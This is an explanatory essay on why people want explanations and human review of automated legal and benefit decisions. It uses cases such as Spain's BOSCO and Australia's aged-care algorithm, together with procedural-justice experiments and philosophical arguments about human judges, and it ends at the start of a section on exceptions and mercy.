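# Why people demand explanations and human final review of machine legal decisions, and whether demand falls with experience

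## What do people want when they ask for reasons and a human decision?

Public agencies, courts and tribunals now use software to recommend or make decisions about individual people, such as whether a household gets a benefit, whether a defendant gets bail, or who wins a small claim. In an automated decision, the software decides the case without a human. In a hybrid decision, a human sees the software's recommendation and makes the final decision. People affected by these decisions commonly ask for an explanation of the result, and many want a human to make the final decision. Each request has several parts, and an agency can grant one part and withhold the rest, so it helps to separate the parts before asking how strongly people want them.

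Spain subsidizes the electricity bills of poor and vulnerable households, and BOSCO, a program run by the ministry in charge of energy, decides the applications. For somebody on less than 940 euros a month, the discount was worth 85 euros a year. By the end of 2018, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, BOSCO had approved close to 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million eligible people and refused more than half a million applicants. Some of the refusals were wrong. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that had built a website to help people apply, heard from several rejected applicants and found that BOSCO did not review each claim properly. For example, it automatically rejected retired widows who earned too much for the means test they had applied under, even if they still qualified because of their status.

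That widow could object in at least six ways. She could ask:

- to know that a program turned her down;
- to get the reasons for her own refusal;
- to understand how the program works in general;
- to put her case before anyone or anything decides it;
- to have a human make the decision;
- to appeal to a human afterwards.

People can hardly ask for reasons or a human decision if they don't know that a program was involved. This is not always obvious, even to the agency. In Australia, government systems cancelled the income support of 9,642 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024, although Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to weigh each person's circumstances first. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* (2025) reports that the agencies' own quality checks missed this for more than two years. A job seeker who received a cancellation notice had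 little chance of noticing it sooner.

Individualised reasons say how the rule applied to a person's facts, rather than just stating the rule. Even a true individualised reason can hide a mistake. "Your income is above the limit" would be true for the widow, but it would not reveal that BOSCO never considered another ground of entitlement. She needs to be told which tests the program ran and which it skipped.

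Civio, by contrast, asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, to confirm what applicants had told it and to look for other faults. Its aim was interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a system gets from inputs to result. This helps applicants as a group more than any one of them, since most refused widows have no use for source code. The ministry's side objected first on copyright grounds, then on security grounds, and in 2024 Spain's National Court accepted an expert report that publication would expose the ministry's computers to attack. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) complained that the judges had ignored people's right to understand an application that decides without any official intervening. The Supreme Court ordered the code's release the next year, seven years after the first request (Civio, 2025).

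In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) distinguish general explanations, which cover how a system typically handles its inputs, how well it performs and who audited it, from specific ones, which cover how it produced a particular output. An agency can publish a general explanation before the system handles any cases, but can give a specific one only after there is a result. They illustrate general explanations with ADELE, a pilot tool for Italian and Bulgarian judges that predicts case outcomes but cannot explain individual predictions.

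People can be heard by a human without having a human decide, as happens in Australia's home-care scheme for older people. A professional interviews the applicant and records the answers, then two algorithms set the level of funding and the priority. The assessor may not replace the algorithms' result even when it looks clinically wrong, as SocialMag reported in *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors*. Applicants therefore get something close to what researchers call voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker beforehand, but the person who hears them does not make the decision. One level up or down can mean a difference of 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints against the federal government, called for a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm,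 according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Conversely, a human official can decide a claim from the paperwork without ever hearing from the claimant.

Final human review means a check by a person who has the power to change the result, either before the decision issues or on appeal. The timing determines who has to do the work. Review beforehand requires an official's attention in every case and no effort from the claimant. Review on appeal reaches only the people who notice a mistake and have the stamina to pursue it. It also depends on people getting reasons. The Hindustan Times noted in *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (2026) that older Australians can appeal but often do not know what lay behind their score. About 800 had asked for a review by then.

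Reaching a human may still not be enough. The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which merges government databases into a profile of each resident, to remove people from the list for subsidised food. Those removed have to prove they are entitled to it, and even when they did, officials often upheld the algorithm's decision, according to an investigation on the site of the Pulitzer Center. Bismillah Bee, whose family held a poverty card from 2006, had been waiting more than seven years for her rations. Officials accepted the error but then gave her a different reason for refusing, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. The extreme case is nominal review, which exists on paper but involves little or no scrutiny.

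### The psychology of fair procedure

In the 1970s, long before software decided benefit claims, psychologists began studying why people care about hearings and reasons as well as the money. Their subject is procedural justice, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result.

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, distinguished process control, which is control over the presentation of evidence and argument in a dispute, from decision control, which is control over the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, sorts familiar procedures by how much of each the parties keep. Two people who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but keep the decision. In an adversarial trial they largely keep process control but give up the decision, and before an official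 who both investigates and rules, they give up both. When Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students, leaving out loaded words like "judge" and "lawyer", a strong majority picked the adversarial one as fairest. The students were content to hand over the decision so long as the parties kept control of the argument. A BOSCO applicant has neither kind of control. She supplies her details, but those the program does not check have no effect on the result.

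In 1980, Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria with little overlap. A fair procedure treats people alike (consistency), keeps out favouritism (bias suppression), reaches results of objectively good quality (accuracy), allows bad results to be fixed (correctability), involves the people it affects (representation) and fits general moral standards (ethicality). These criteria can conflict. Australia removed the assessors' override so that thousands of applicants would get consistent results, but this gave up correction at the point where a professional was best placed to notice a mistake. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) describes the same conflict in criminal sentencing, where judges can fit the punishment to the offender only if they are free to sentence the same crime differently.

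The psychologist Tom Tyler studied which of these criteria matter to people who have dealt with the law themselves. In the spring of 1984 he had 1,575 Chicago residents interviewed by telephone, and he analysed the answers of 652 who had had real contact with the police or courts in the past year. Seven judgments independently contributed to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly: whether the authorities were trying to be fair, were honest and behaved ethically, whether people had a chance to state their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency was not among them, although four earlier studies had found it to be the main criterion. Perhaps a person with one court case has nothing to compare it with. The finding still matters for software because its advocates claim consistency as one of its chief benefits, as Lopes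 (2025) points out in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*. Tyler also found that the weight of the criteria varied with the situation and not with the kind of person, so there is reason to doubt that one set of safeguards will suit both a camera refund and a prison sentence.

In later work with E. Allan Lind, Tyler gave a shorter account, which Lopes sets out as four expectations. People want voice, even when it is unlikely to change the result; neutrality, meaning even-handed treatment on the facts; respect, which Tyler calls standing, meaning polite treatment as a full member of society; and an authority whose motives they can trust. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, by Tyler and colleagues, groups voice and neutrality under decision-making, and respect and trust under personal treatment. Software can plausibly be called neutral, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a program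 to respect anyone or have motives.

Some of the best evidence that people mean what they tell interviewers comes from New Jersey. In the 1980s the state tried to clear its backlog of car-accident suits by sending those worth up to 15,000 dollars to quick, non-binding arbitration. Instead, cases took longer, and private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent because litigants who would once have settled now chose a hearing. The reason they gave most often was to "tell my side of the story", which they rated above winning or saving money. MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, interprets this as people showing their preferences through their actions. He also reports that in federal arbitration in nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more closely related to their view of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

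Tyler extended the point from single rulings to the law in general, arguing that people obey it partly because they see it as fair. If he is right, a government that automates its decisions in a way people find unfair risks losing some compliance as well as goodwill. But the field studies behind this claim are largely correlational, and people who already trust the authorities may both obey the law and rate its procedures favorably.

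There are two broad views of why procedure matters. The instrumental view is that it improves results, as when a hearing lets a widow correct a decision that overlooked her husband's death. The non-instrumental view is that procedure matters because of how it treats people, so the state owes her a hearing even if nothing she says could change the outcome. Metikoš and Van Domselaar make the same distinction about the right to contest a machine's output, which may serve to correct errors or to honour the litigant's dignity. The two views recommend the same safeguards for most purposes, but they differ over a machine that makes almost no mistakes. If people want human review for instrumental reasons, their demand should fade as they learn that the software is accurate, whereas people who want respect have no reason to stop asking for review.

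### Measuring fairness, and what the ratings leave out

Researchers usually measure perceived fairness by asking for a rating from 1 to 7. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports a typical vignette experiment, in which people read randomly varied versions of a short story and rate what happened. Its 1,710 American participants each read about John Smith, who is denied a camera refund, bail or a lighter sentence. The story also varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether John could follow the decision method, making 24 versions in all. It described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent, so that any difference in ratings would not simply come from describing the machine as worse. Participants then rated their agreement that the decision procedure was fair, from "strongly disagree" (1)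 to "strongly agree" (7). Separate questions covered the decision-maker's accuracy, its thoroughness, its understanding of John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had his say.

Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings shows the feature's effect. But nobody in the study lost a camera or a night's liberty, and a half-point difference on a seven-point scale doesn't show how many people would appeal or stop paying their fines. Tyler's Chicago interviews covered real encounters but had no random assignment. MacCoun defends the field on the grounds that studies with such different weaknesses keep finding that process matters to people.

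None of these methods measures whether a procedure is actually fair, meaning that it gets the facts and the law right, treats like cases alike and gives people what it owes them. To measure that, someone has to check the decisions themselves, as Civio did when it compared what BOSCO was doing with the subsidy rules. A procedure can seem more or less fair than it is. In Thibaut and Walker's research, students judged the adversarial format fairest, but it gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the facts than an inquiry by a neutral third party did. MacCoun worries that valuing voice and courtesy leaves people open to manipulation, since an authority can provide both without changing anything of substance. For example, a widow who was refused after a sympathetic interview might rate the process a 6 and still not receive the 85 euros.

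The Australian home-care case points in the opposite direction. Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness, citing its rigid rules and the lack of any meaningful public account of how it turned answers into results. He did not assess whether the algorithm's funding levels were clinically right, and recommended an independent clinical evaluation to find out. That evaluation would require people to review case files, not a survey of older Australians.

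## Do people rate machine decisions as less fair, and by how much?

Americans rate machine decisions as less fair than human ones by about half a point on a seven-point scale when researchers describe the human and the machine as equally competent. That estimate comes from two experiments that Chen and colleagues ran in September 2020 and March 2021, using quotas to match the US population on age, gender, race and politics. Researchers who asked about other disputes or surveyed people in other countries have found smaller gaps, no gap, and in a few cases a preference for the machine.

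### Two American experiments

The 2020 experiment uses three cases about a man named John Smith, each requiring a different kind of judgement. In the refund case, he says a 2,500-dollar camera arrived with a smudge on the lens, and the arbitrator has to decide whether the smudge exists and whether it discolours his photographs. In the bail case, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and the court has to predict whether he will flee or reoffend. In the sentencing case, he robbed a bank and waved a gun to hurry the teller, who died of a heart attack. The court has to weigh the crime, his history and the stress he was under, and it sentences him to fifteen years from a legal range of five to fifteen.

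On average, people scored the machine 0.466 points lower than the human. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence for a killing. We would expect it to widen in that order if people think machines can check facts but can't weigh blame. But differences that small between the cases could easily be chance, and with 1,710 people spread over 24 versions, the experiment would probably have missed a gap twice as wide in sentencing as in refunds. Chen and colleagues report that the gap did not vary by type of case, but it would be safer to say that they could not detect any variation.

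The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of decision-maker did. Ratings averaged 3.59 for a human arbitrator who refused the refund and 4.42 for an algorithm that sent John to prison for fifteen years. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see a public court as fairer than private arbitration, whether a human or an algorithm decides.

The 2020 data also contained a hint that a hearing raised fairness ratings more for the human judge than for the algorithm. To check this, the researchers ran the bail case again in 2021 with 5,086 people. This time the algorithm's average rating was 0.578 lower than the human judge's. The human judge averaged about 4.8 and the algorithm about 4.2, so both were above the neutral point of 4, the algorithm only slightly. Individual ratings varied a lot. If you picked one participant who had read about the human judge and one who had read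 about the algorithm, the first would have given the higher rating only about six times in ten, leaving ties aside.

### What a hearing and a clear method add

In the machine version of the hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words for the algorithm, which assesses his credibility and emotions. When the method is interpretable, it is a flowchart that lets John or anyone else work out how much each factor counted and what would have happened if one had been different. When it is not, the reasoning is rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms. The comparison tests interpretability rather than individualised reasons, because participants learn that John could follow the method but are never given the reasons for the decision in his case.

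In the 2021 experiment a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.287 and a clear method raised it by 0.295, averaged over human and machine. Together they come to 0.582, almost exactly the size of the gap. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Their regression coefficients give the following approximate ratings, assuming that the two benefits simply add up:

| | No hearing, opaque method | Hearing, clear method |
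|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.42 | 5.12 |
| Algorithm | 3.95 | 4.43 |

An algorithm that offers both safeguards is rated about as fair as a human who offers neither, and Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. A human who offers both is still rated about 0.7 higher than an algorithm that does. The human may gain slightly more from each safeguard (0.36 against 0.23 for the hearing, and 0.34 against 0.26 for the clear method), but these differences were not statistically significant.

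The value of using a hearing or a clear method to offset the fairness gap depends on what the human process already offers. Chen and colleagues point out that many human decisions come without a hearing and are hard to follow, and that a machine might provide both a hearing and a clear method more cheaply. This is plausible for a benefits office that decides claims from paperwork, but much less so for a criminal court that already hears the defendant, where replacing the judge would lower perceived fairness however good the machine's hearing was. Cost also matters less for the clear method than for the hearing, since human officials can follow a flowchart too. An agency could give its staff the flowchart it wrote for its software, and people would then again rate the human decisions as fairer.

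Chen and colleagues also give reasons not to maximise fairness ratings. They worry that an agency could raise ratings by offering long hearings that have no effect on the result, or soothing explanations that are untrue. They note that a fully clear method invites people to game it when the software relies on indirect signs of the conduct the law regulates. In their example, a machine fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily, so a reckless driver who knows this can repaint a red car black and keep speeding.

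### Why the machine scores lower

Chen and colleagues used participants' other ratings, of accuracy, thoroughness, understanding and voice, in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate belief. If people rate algorithms as less fair only because they expect them to make more mistakes, two participants who rate the decision-maker as equally accurate should give the same fairness rating, even if one read about a human and the other about an algorithm.

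Perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the 2021 gap, perceived thoroughness for 27.3 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. About 30 per cent of the gap remains unexplained. It might come from unfamiliarity, worries about who is responsible for mistakes, or a plain dislike of machines in that role.

The accuracy result is surprising because everyone had read that the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm, could predict flight and further offences "to a very high degree of accuracy". People evidently did not believe this equally of both. An agency that only announces that its software is accurate should expect some of the same doubt.

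Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, with good reason. They assigned the decision-maker at random, but they couldn't assign beliefs, so the percentages are only right if nothing else pushes a person's beliefs and fairness ratings in the same direction. General trust in the legal system could do this. They measured and adjusted for it, but they concede that no data can verify the assumption as a whole. Participants also rated fairness before accuracy, so someone who had just called the procedure unfair may have marked down its accuracy to match.

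Voice mattered to participants, but it explains only a tiny share of their preference for the human. Giving John a hearing raised the rating by 0.287. The story stated whether he got one in the same way for humans and algorithms, so the type of decision-maker could do little to change how heard he seemed.

Chen and colleagues predict from these shares that if people mark machines down mainly for expected mistakes, proof that a machine makes fewer of them should shrink the gap and might reverse it. This prediction follows the instrumental view of procedure, that it matters because it improves results. They did not test it, since they never varied how accurate the decision-maker was. They also limit it to areas where a right answer exists and someone can check it. The smudge on the lens meets both conditions. Bail meets them only in part, because nobody finds out whether a person the court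 kept in jail would have fled. For the length of a prison sentence, there may be no right answer to check.

### Where people would rather have the machine

*Algorithms in the court*, an article on which parts of judging people will accept from software, describes the wider research as mixed, with some studies finding that the gap depends on the task. Fujita and Watamura (2026) examine this in the most detail in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*. They asked 1,384 people in Japan whether a human or an AI should decide each of 46 disputes, each described in one sentence, on a scale from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human"). The average answer leaned towards the AI for only two disputes, a crash after drivers ran a red light (2.46) and an online scam (2.48). Copyright and patent disputes were very close to the midpoint of 2.5. People most wanted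 a human for divorce (3.06), violence towards a child (3.03) and murder (3.02).

The disputes fell into two broad groups. In one, someone, often a company, had broken a formal rule, as with leaked customer data or misleading advertising. The other covered family conflicts and violence between people. Respondents leaned towards a human in both, but more strongly for family and violence (2.89) than for rule-breaking (2.65). Chen and colleagues may have seen so little variation partly because their three cases included no family dispute, and partly because each participant read a single story, whereas the Japanese respondents rated all 46 disputes and could compare them.

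In December 2024 Fujita and Watamura put the same disputes to a new group of 596 people, this time on a five-point scale where 3 meant "neither". Of the 46 averages, 43 favoured the AI. Only divorce, child custody and helping someone to commit suicide leaned towards a human. Fujita and Watamura compared the averages with 2.5, the midpoint of the earlier four-point scale, and so concluded that people still favoured humans for both groups of disputes, rule-breaking (average 2.67) and family and violence (3.12). Against the correct midpoint of 3, the rule-breaking average leans towards the AI and the family and violence average leans slightly towards a human.

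The two surveys differ in too many ways to show that the country changed its mind in a year or so. The second one offered a neutral answer and described the disputes to some respondents as routine matters with established precedents. It also excluded 67 per cent of its recruits, mostly for failing checks on whether they had read and understood the instructions, and those who remained may be more comfortable with technology than most people. The question also differs from Chen and colleagues'. Respondents said who should decide, and they could prefer an AI for a scam case because it is quick, without thinking it fairer.

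In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese participants to act as jurors. Japan's lay judges decide sentences together with professional judges, so it was natural to show participants advice. Each participant read about a killing for which a judge and an AI gave different recommendations, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. The participant then chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). In one experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either after regular beatings or because his chronic illness had worn her out. In the other, a man had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to move out.

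In the first experiment, the average sentence was 3.43 for the beaten wife and 5.20 for the tired one, and it made no detectable difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. The second experiment gave the same result. The researchers had expected people to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy.

This is weaker evidence of equal trust than it looks, because no group decided without advice. The data fit jurors who gave the judge and the AI equal weight, but also jurors who ignored both and went by the facts. The jurors also made the final decision themselves, so their position was very different from John Smith's. The experiments measured deference rather than perceived fairness. Watamura and colleagues suggest several explanations, including growing familiarity with ChatGPT and the possibility that journals may favor studies that find distrust of algorithms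 over those that don't.

### Countries and groups

Chen and colleagues warn that their results describe the United States and may not apply to other legal cultures. The Japanese studies fit that warning, but national culture may explain less than it seems to. Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, surveyed 17,000 people in 16 mostly rich countries and offered them eight possible reasons for governments to use algorithms. The share who accepted more than half of the reasons was 55.6 per cent overall and ranged from 44.3 per cent in France to 67.2 per cent in Italy, but differences in the age, education, gender and income of the samples explained most of that spread. Older and better-educated respondents accepted more reasons. Women accepted fewer, as did people on low incomes, who are also the most likely to depend on a system like Spain's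 BOSCO.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sidhu and colleagues asked whether particular reasons for using algorithms were good ones, and a narrow majority mostly agreed. They also cite a 2019 survey in several European countries that made people choose between a human and an algorithm to make decisions about them. Sixty-four per cent preferred the human, and 16 per cent preferred the algorithm.

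Race complicates the picture in the United States, because people differ in how they expect human officials to treat them. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 Americans online, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge in the story relied on expertise alone, consulted an AI tool as well, or relied on the tool entirely. On a five-point scale of procedural justice the three judges averaged 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21. Here are the ratings for the judge who used only expertise and the judge who relied wholly on the AI:

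| | Bail: expertise | Bail: AI | Gap | Sentencing: expertise | Sentencing: AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.48 | 3.09 | 0.39 | 3.59 | 3.49 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 3.36 | 3.21 | 0.15 | 3.44 | 3.09 | 0.35 |
| White | 3.38 | 3.15 | 0.23 | 3.41 | 3.21 | 0.20 |

According to the article's abstract, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more and saw them as fairer. The table supports this only for sentencing by a judge who relies wholly on the tool. In bail, Black participants had the widest gap of the three groups. Averaged across bail and sentencing, the gap is between 0.21 and 0.25 for every group. Black participants also rated judges slightly higher with or without AI, but that is a different finding. The reversal between bail and sentencing is statistically significant, but I would want to see it again in a new sample before basing an explanation on it.

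The evidence is more suggestive when the human alternative is a police officer. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, studied red-light cameras, starting from the theory that people view public services more favourably when the officials share their background. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Black Americans supported the cameras significantly more than white Americans did, specifically when the researchers had drawn their attention to the racial make-up of the local police. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition*, a survey experiment with a representative US sample, found that presenting traffic cameras as a matter of racial justice nearly doubled the odds of support. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from an 11 per cent increase to a threefold one.

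Black Americans' views of automation vary with its use. In a Pew survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite, 45 per cent of Black respondents and 25 per cent of white ones thought it fair to use algorithms for personal finance scores. But 61 per cent of Black respondents called criminal risk scores unfair, compared with 49 per cent of white ones. Unlike a camera that records whether a car crossed a line, a risk score draws on past records, and people who think the police and courts have treated them unfairly have reason to distrust those records.

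People seem to compare the machine with the human they would expect to face. Chen and colleagues' stories described a very experienced judge who predicts accurately. A person who expects a hurried or prejudiced judge may see a smaller gap in fairness between the judge and the machine, or none.

### How much the ratings can tell

Most of these participants were onlookers with nothing at stake. John Smith also lost in every version of his story, so the American experiments do not show how people see a machine that rules in their favour.

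In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants earned tokens, later exchanged for cash, from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. A human or an algorithm then redistributed the earnings between two participants, who had each said beforehand which they wanted. The algorithm had learned from people's choices in an earlier study. More than 64 per cent chose the algorithm, and it made little difference whether the human had information that might lead to favouritism. Yet after seeing the result, people were slightly more satisfied with a human's decision than with an algorithm's, whatever the split. They reacted worst to decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

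People may therefore choose a machine and still rate its decisions as less fair, so a fairness gap on a survey is a poor guide to what people would choose. The setting was very different from a courtroom, though, because the human was an anonymous stranger with no training. Many people who would avoid letting a stranger decide their bonus might still prefer a judge to a machine.

In three survey experiments by Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, police and legal professionals also said they were sceptical about algorithms but showed they were willing to use them.

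Online participants also skim. In the 2021 bail experiment, 78 to 81 per cent correctly recalled whether John had had a hearing, when guessing alone would have given about 50 per cent. Inattentive readers tend to blur real differences, so the true effect of a hearing may be larger than 0.287. In Fujita and Watamura's first survey, the contrast between family and rule-breaking disputes was about a fifth larger among careful readers than in the full sample. But excluding inattentive readers has drawbacks too, as with the two-thirds that Fujita and Watamura left out.

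Some of the gap may also be a reaction to unfamiliarity, since people are used to human judges. Chen and colleagues set the machine version of their bail story in a state that leaves bail to an algorithm, an arrangement few Americans would recognise. Participants encountered the idea only once, so the vignettes cannot separate this reaction from a settled objection to machines.

Finally, Chen and colleagues ran the American experiments with the clearest results before ChatGPT existed. Their 2022 article cites reading-comprehension software whose accuracy fell from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent when researchers added ungrammatical distractions to the text. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2025), in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, call large language models a "game changer" and note that GPT-4 passed a bar exam. Today's models are far stronger. A participant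 in 2020 had little to go on when picturing a hearing before a computer. Someone reading the same story now might imagine a fluent conversation, and might also remember a chatbot getting something wrong.

The newer studies do not show which of these matters more. Fine and colleagues' gap of 0.23 is about 6 per cent of their scale, compared with about 10 per cent in the 2021 bail experiment. But the judge in their study stayed in the courtroom even when relying wholly on the tool, and three of the four questions in their measure asked about judges in general. The gap may be smaller because of those differences, not because Americans' views have changed.

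## What are the reasons for insisting on a human judge?

People may rate machine decisions as less fair for good reasons, or only because the idea is unfamiliar. Lawyers and philosophers have given five main reasons for preferring a human judge. A human can catch mistakes and answer for them, can listen to argument, can treat the claimant as somebody with a view of her own, could one day be in her position, and can make an exception in a case that no rule-maker foresaw. Catching mistakes matters because it leads to better decisions, while the other reasons depend at least partly on how a state ought to treat people. Two American law professors, Aziz Huq and Eugene Volokh, have argued at length against insisting on a human judge, and some of their replies are strong.

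### Catching mistakes and answering for them

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance. Nobody noticed the error until one person took the trouble to look into the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story, and Huq (2020), who opposes a right to a human decision, calls it perhaps the most powerful example in favor of one in *A Right to a Human Decision*.

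One argument for a human judge is that people need a way to correct mistakes in their own cases. Every database contains errors, and every program leaves out some fact that matters to somebody. The person affected often knows what is wrong because the facts are about her own life, but she can't explain it to a program that has already decided her case. The state should therefore give her a human who can hear her explanation and change the result. Those who care about accountability also argue that somebody should answer for the mistake, for example by losing their job, which a program cannot do.

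Huq replies that a right to human review also helps people with weaker claims than Catherine Taylor's. He imagines an Elizabeth Taylor, whose claim the program rightly refused and who appeals anyway. A reviewer cannot easily tell her case from Catherine's. The people with the best cases do not necessarily appeal most, since money, know-how and social class probably predict who does. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of school grades. If most objections come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, some of those parents will win and the marks will become less accurate overall.

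Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the 50 appeal, and so do 200 of those whom it rightly refused. If the reviewer decides 80 per cent of the appeals correctly, she rescues 24 people and wrongly pays 40, and the number of wrong decisions goes up from 50 to 66. She would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time before the appeals reduced it. (Huq cites studies in which human overrides made predictions worse.)

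But this sum counts all errors as equally bad. An agency should keep the appeals, even with the weaker reviewer, if it thinks refusing a poor widow is twice as bad as paying 85 euros to somebody just over the limit. Huq points out that mistakes in a person's favor can also harm others, since a wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime and money paid to the wrong person may not reach somebody in need. So whether to keep appeals depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which differs between an electricity discount and bail.

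Huq adds that a reviewer often has nothing to judge. If the law sets a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, a driver's explanation for doing 60 is irrelevant, but it would matter under a law against driving unreasonably. Many benefit rules are like the speed limit because they list the only facts that count. This supports Huq's argument only if the program applies the rule as written, which BOSCO did not.

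Huq would answer that Spain should repair BOSCO for everybody instead of correcting widows' refusals one at a time, and that individual corrections may even delay the repair. But somebody has to find the fault first. Civio learned of BOSCO's fault from refused applicants, and the Australian agencies that cancelled job seekers' payments did not notice the fault in their own system. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to detect a faulty system, and he notes that agencies can have financial reasons to leave their records uncorrected. Together, these two points support appeals more strongly than he acknowledges.

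Accountability is a weaker reason for putting a human behind each decision. Huq points out that people shape a program throughout, by choosing its goal, its training data and the facts it takes into account. Parliament can hold a minister responsible for the software her department uses. An official who signs whatever the program recommends may only take the blame for a fault she could not have found.

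### Argument and respect

In a 1978 essay, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by how the people it affects take part in it. Voters take part in an election by voting, and the parties to a contract take part by agreeing to it. The parties to a case take part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument for a decision in their favour. Their participation is meaningless unless the person deciding can follow an argument and change her mind because of it. BOSCO reads a fixed set of entries and cannot do that, so on Fuller's view a widow who applies to it gets a result without adjudication.

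Huq builds on Fuller's view that a judge need not always give reasons. He notes that American officials often act without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a state that had to explain everything it did could not function. He also argues that a program's designers supply reasons for it when they build it. But those are reasons for the rule, and the widow still has none specific to her refusal. Fuller recognised that a litigant without such reasons has to take it on trust that anybody considered her argument.

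His account is a stronger objection to simple software than to a language model, which can read a claimant's letter, ask about a missing payslip and reply to each of her points. If a hearing requires only that the decision-maker take in the argument and sometimes change the result because of it, a language model might come closer to meeting that requirement than an official who skims the file. Someone who thinks a hearing requires a decision-maker with a mind will disagree, but needs a further argument for why the mind matters.

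Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, comes closer to giving a reason to insist on a human judge. He argues that applying the law to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has her own view of what she did and what she needs. An authority that ignores that view treats her as a thing to manage. This argument supports requiring human judges only if only a human can pay attention to a person's view, which a defender of AI judges would dispute.

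German constitutional law contains a similar idea. In 2006 the country's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, ruling that this would treat people as objects. Human officials would have given that order, so having a human decide evidently does not guarantee respect, though it may still be necessary.

Huq doubts that as well. He is wary of the word "dignity", for which one survey of US Supreme Court opinions found five different meanings, and he thinks human decision-makers often humiliate people. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, someone may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her quickly and may dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same relief. The comparison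 favours the machine, since people choose to talk to Woebot and it can't stop their benefits.

Huq also suggests that the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law can claim citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part as responsible equals. Huq doesn't find this compelling, but he admits that he may not have a complete response. *Binary Governance*, an article on European data protection law, argues, by contrast, that only individual rights can fully meet concerns about dignity and about whether a decision is justified. That seems right at least for the widow, because an audit might improve BOSCO for everybody who applies after her without anyone having answered her.

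### Judges who could be defendants

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect machines' mistakes to become a weaker reason for insisting on human judges as the technology improves, so they look for a reason that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be on trial herself, so the verdict is an example of citizens governing themselves. A machine can never be sent to prison, so it will never have to live under verdicts like its own, however accurate they are.

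Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the possibility of judge and judged changing places matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. If the point is to give judges a motive for being even-handed, for example, a machine that is even-handed anyway doesn't need the motive. Rejecting this argument requires holding that judgment between equals is valuable in itself, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) do in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They describe it as a reason of principle to keep some decisions in human hands even if machines become better by every practical measure. Experiments will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters.

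Human decision-makers don't always meet this standard either. A visa officer will never need a visa to enter her own country, and the official who decides on an electricity discount probably earns too much to claim it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson develop their argument around the criminal jury, where it fits best because any juror might stand trial. It is a much weaker argument for requiring a human in a benefits office.

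### Exceptions and mercy

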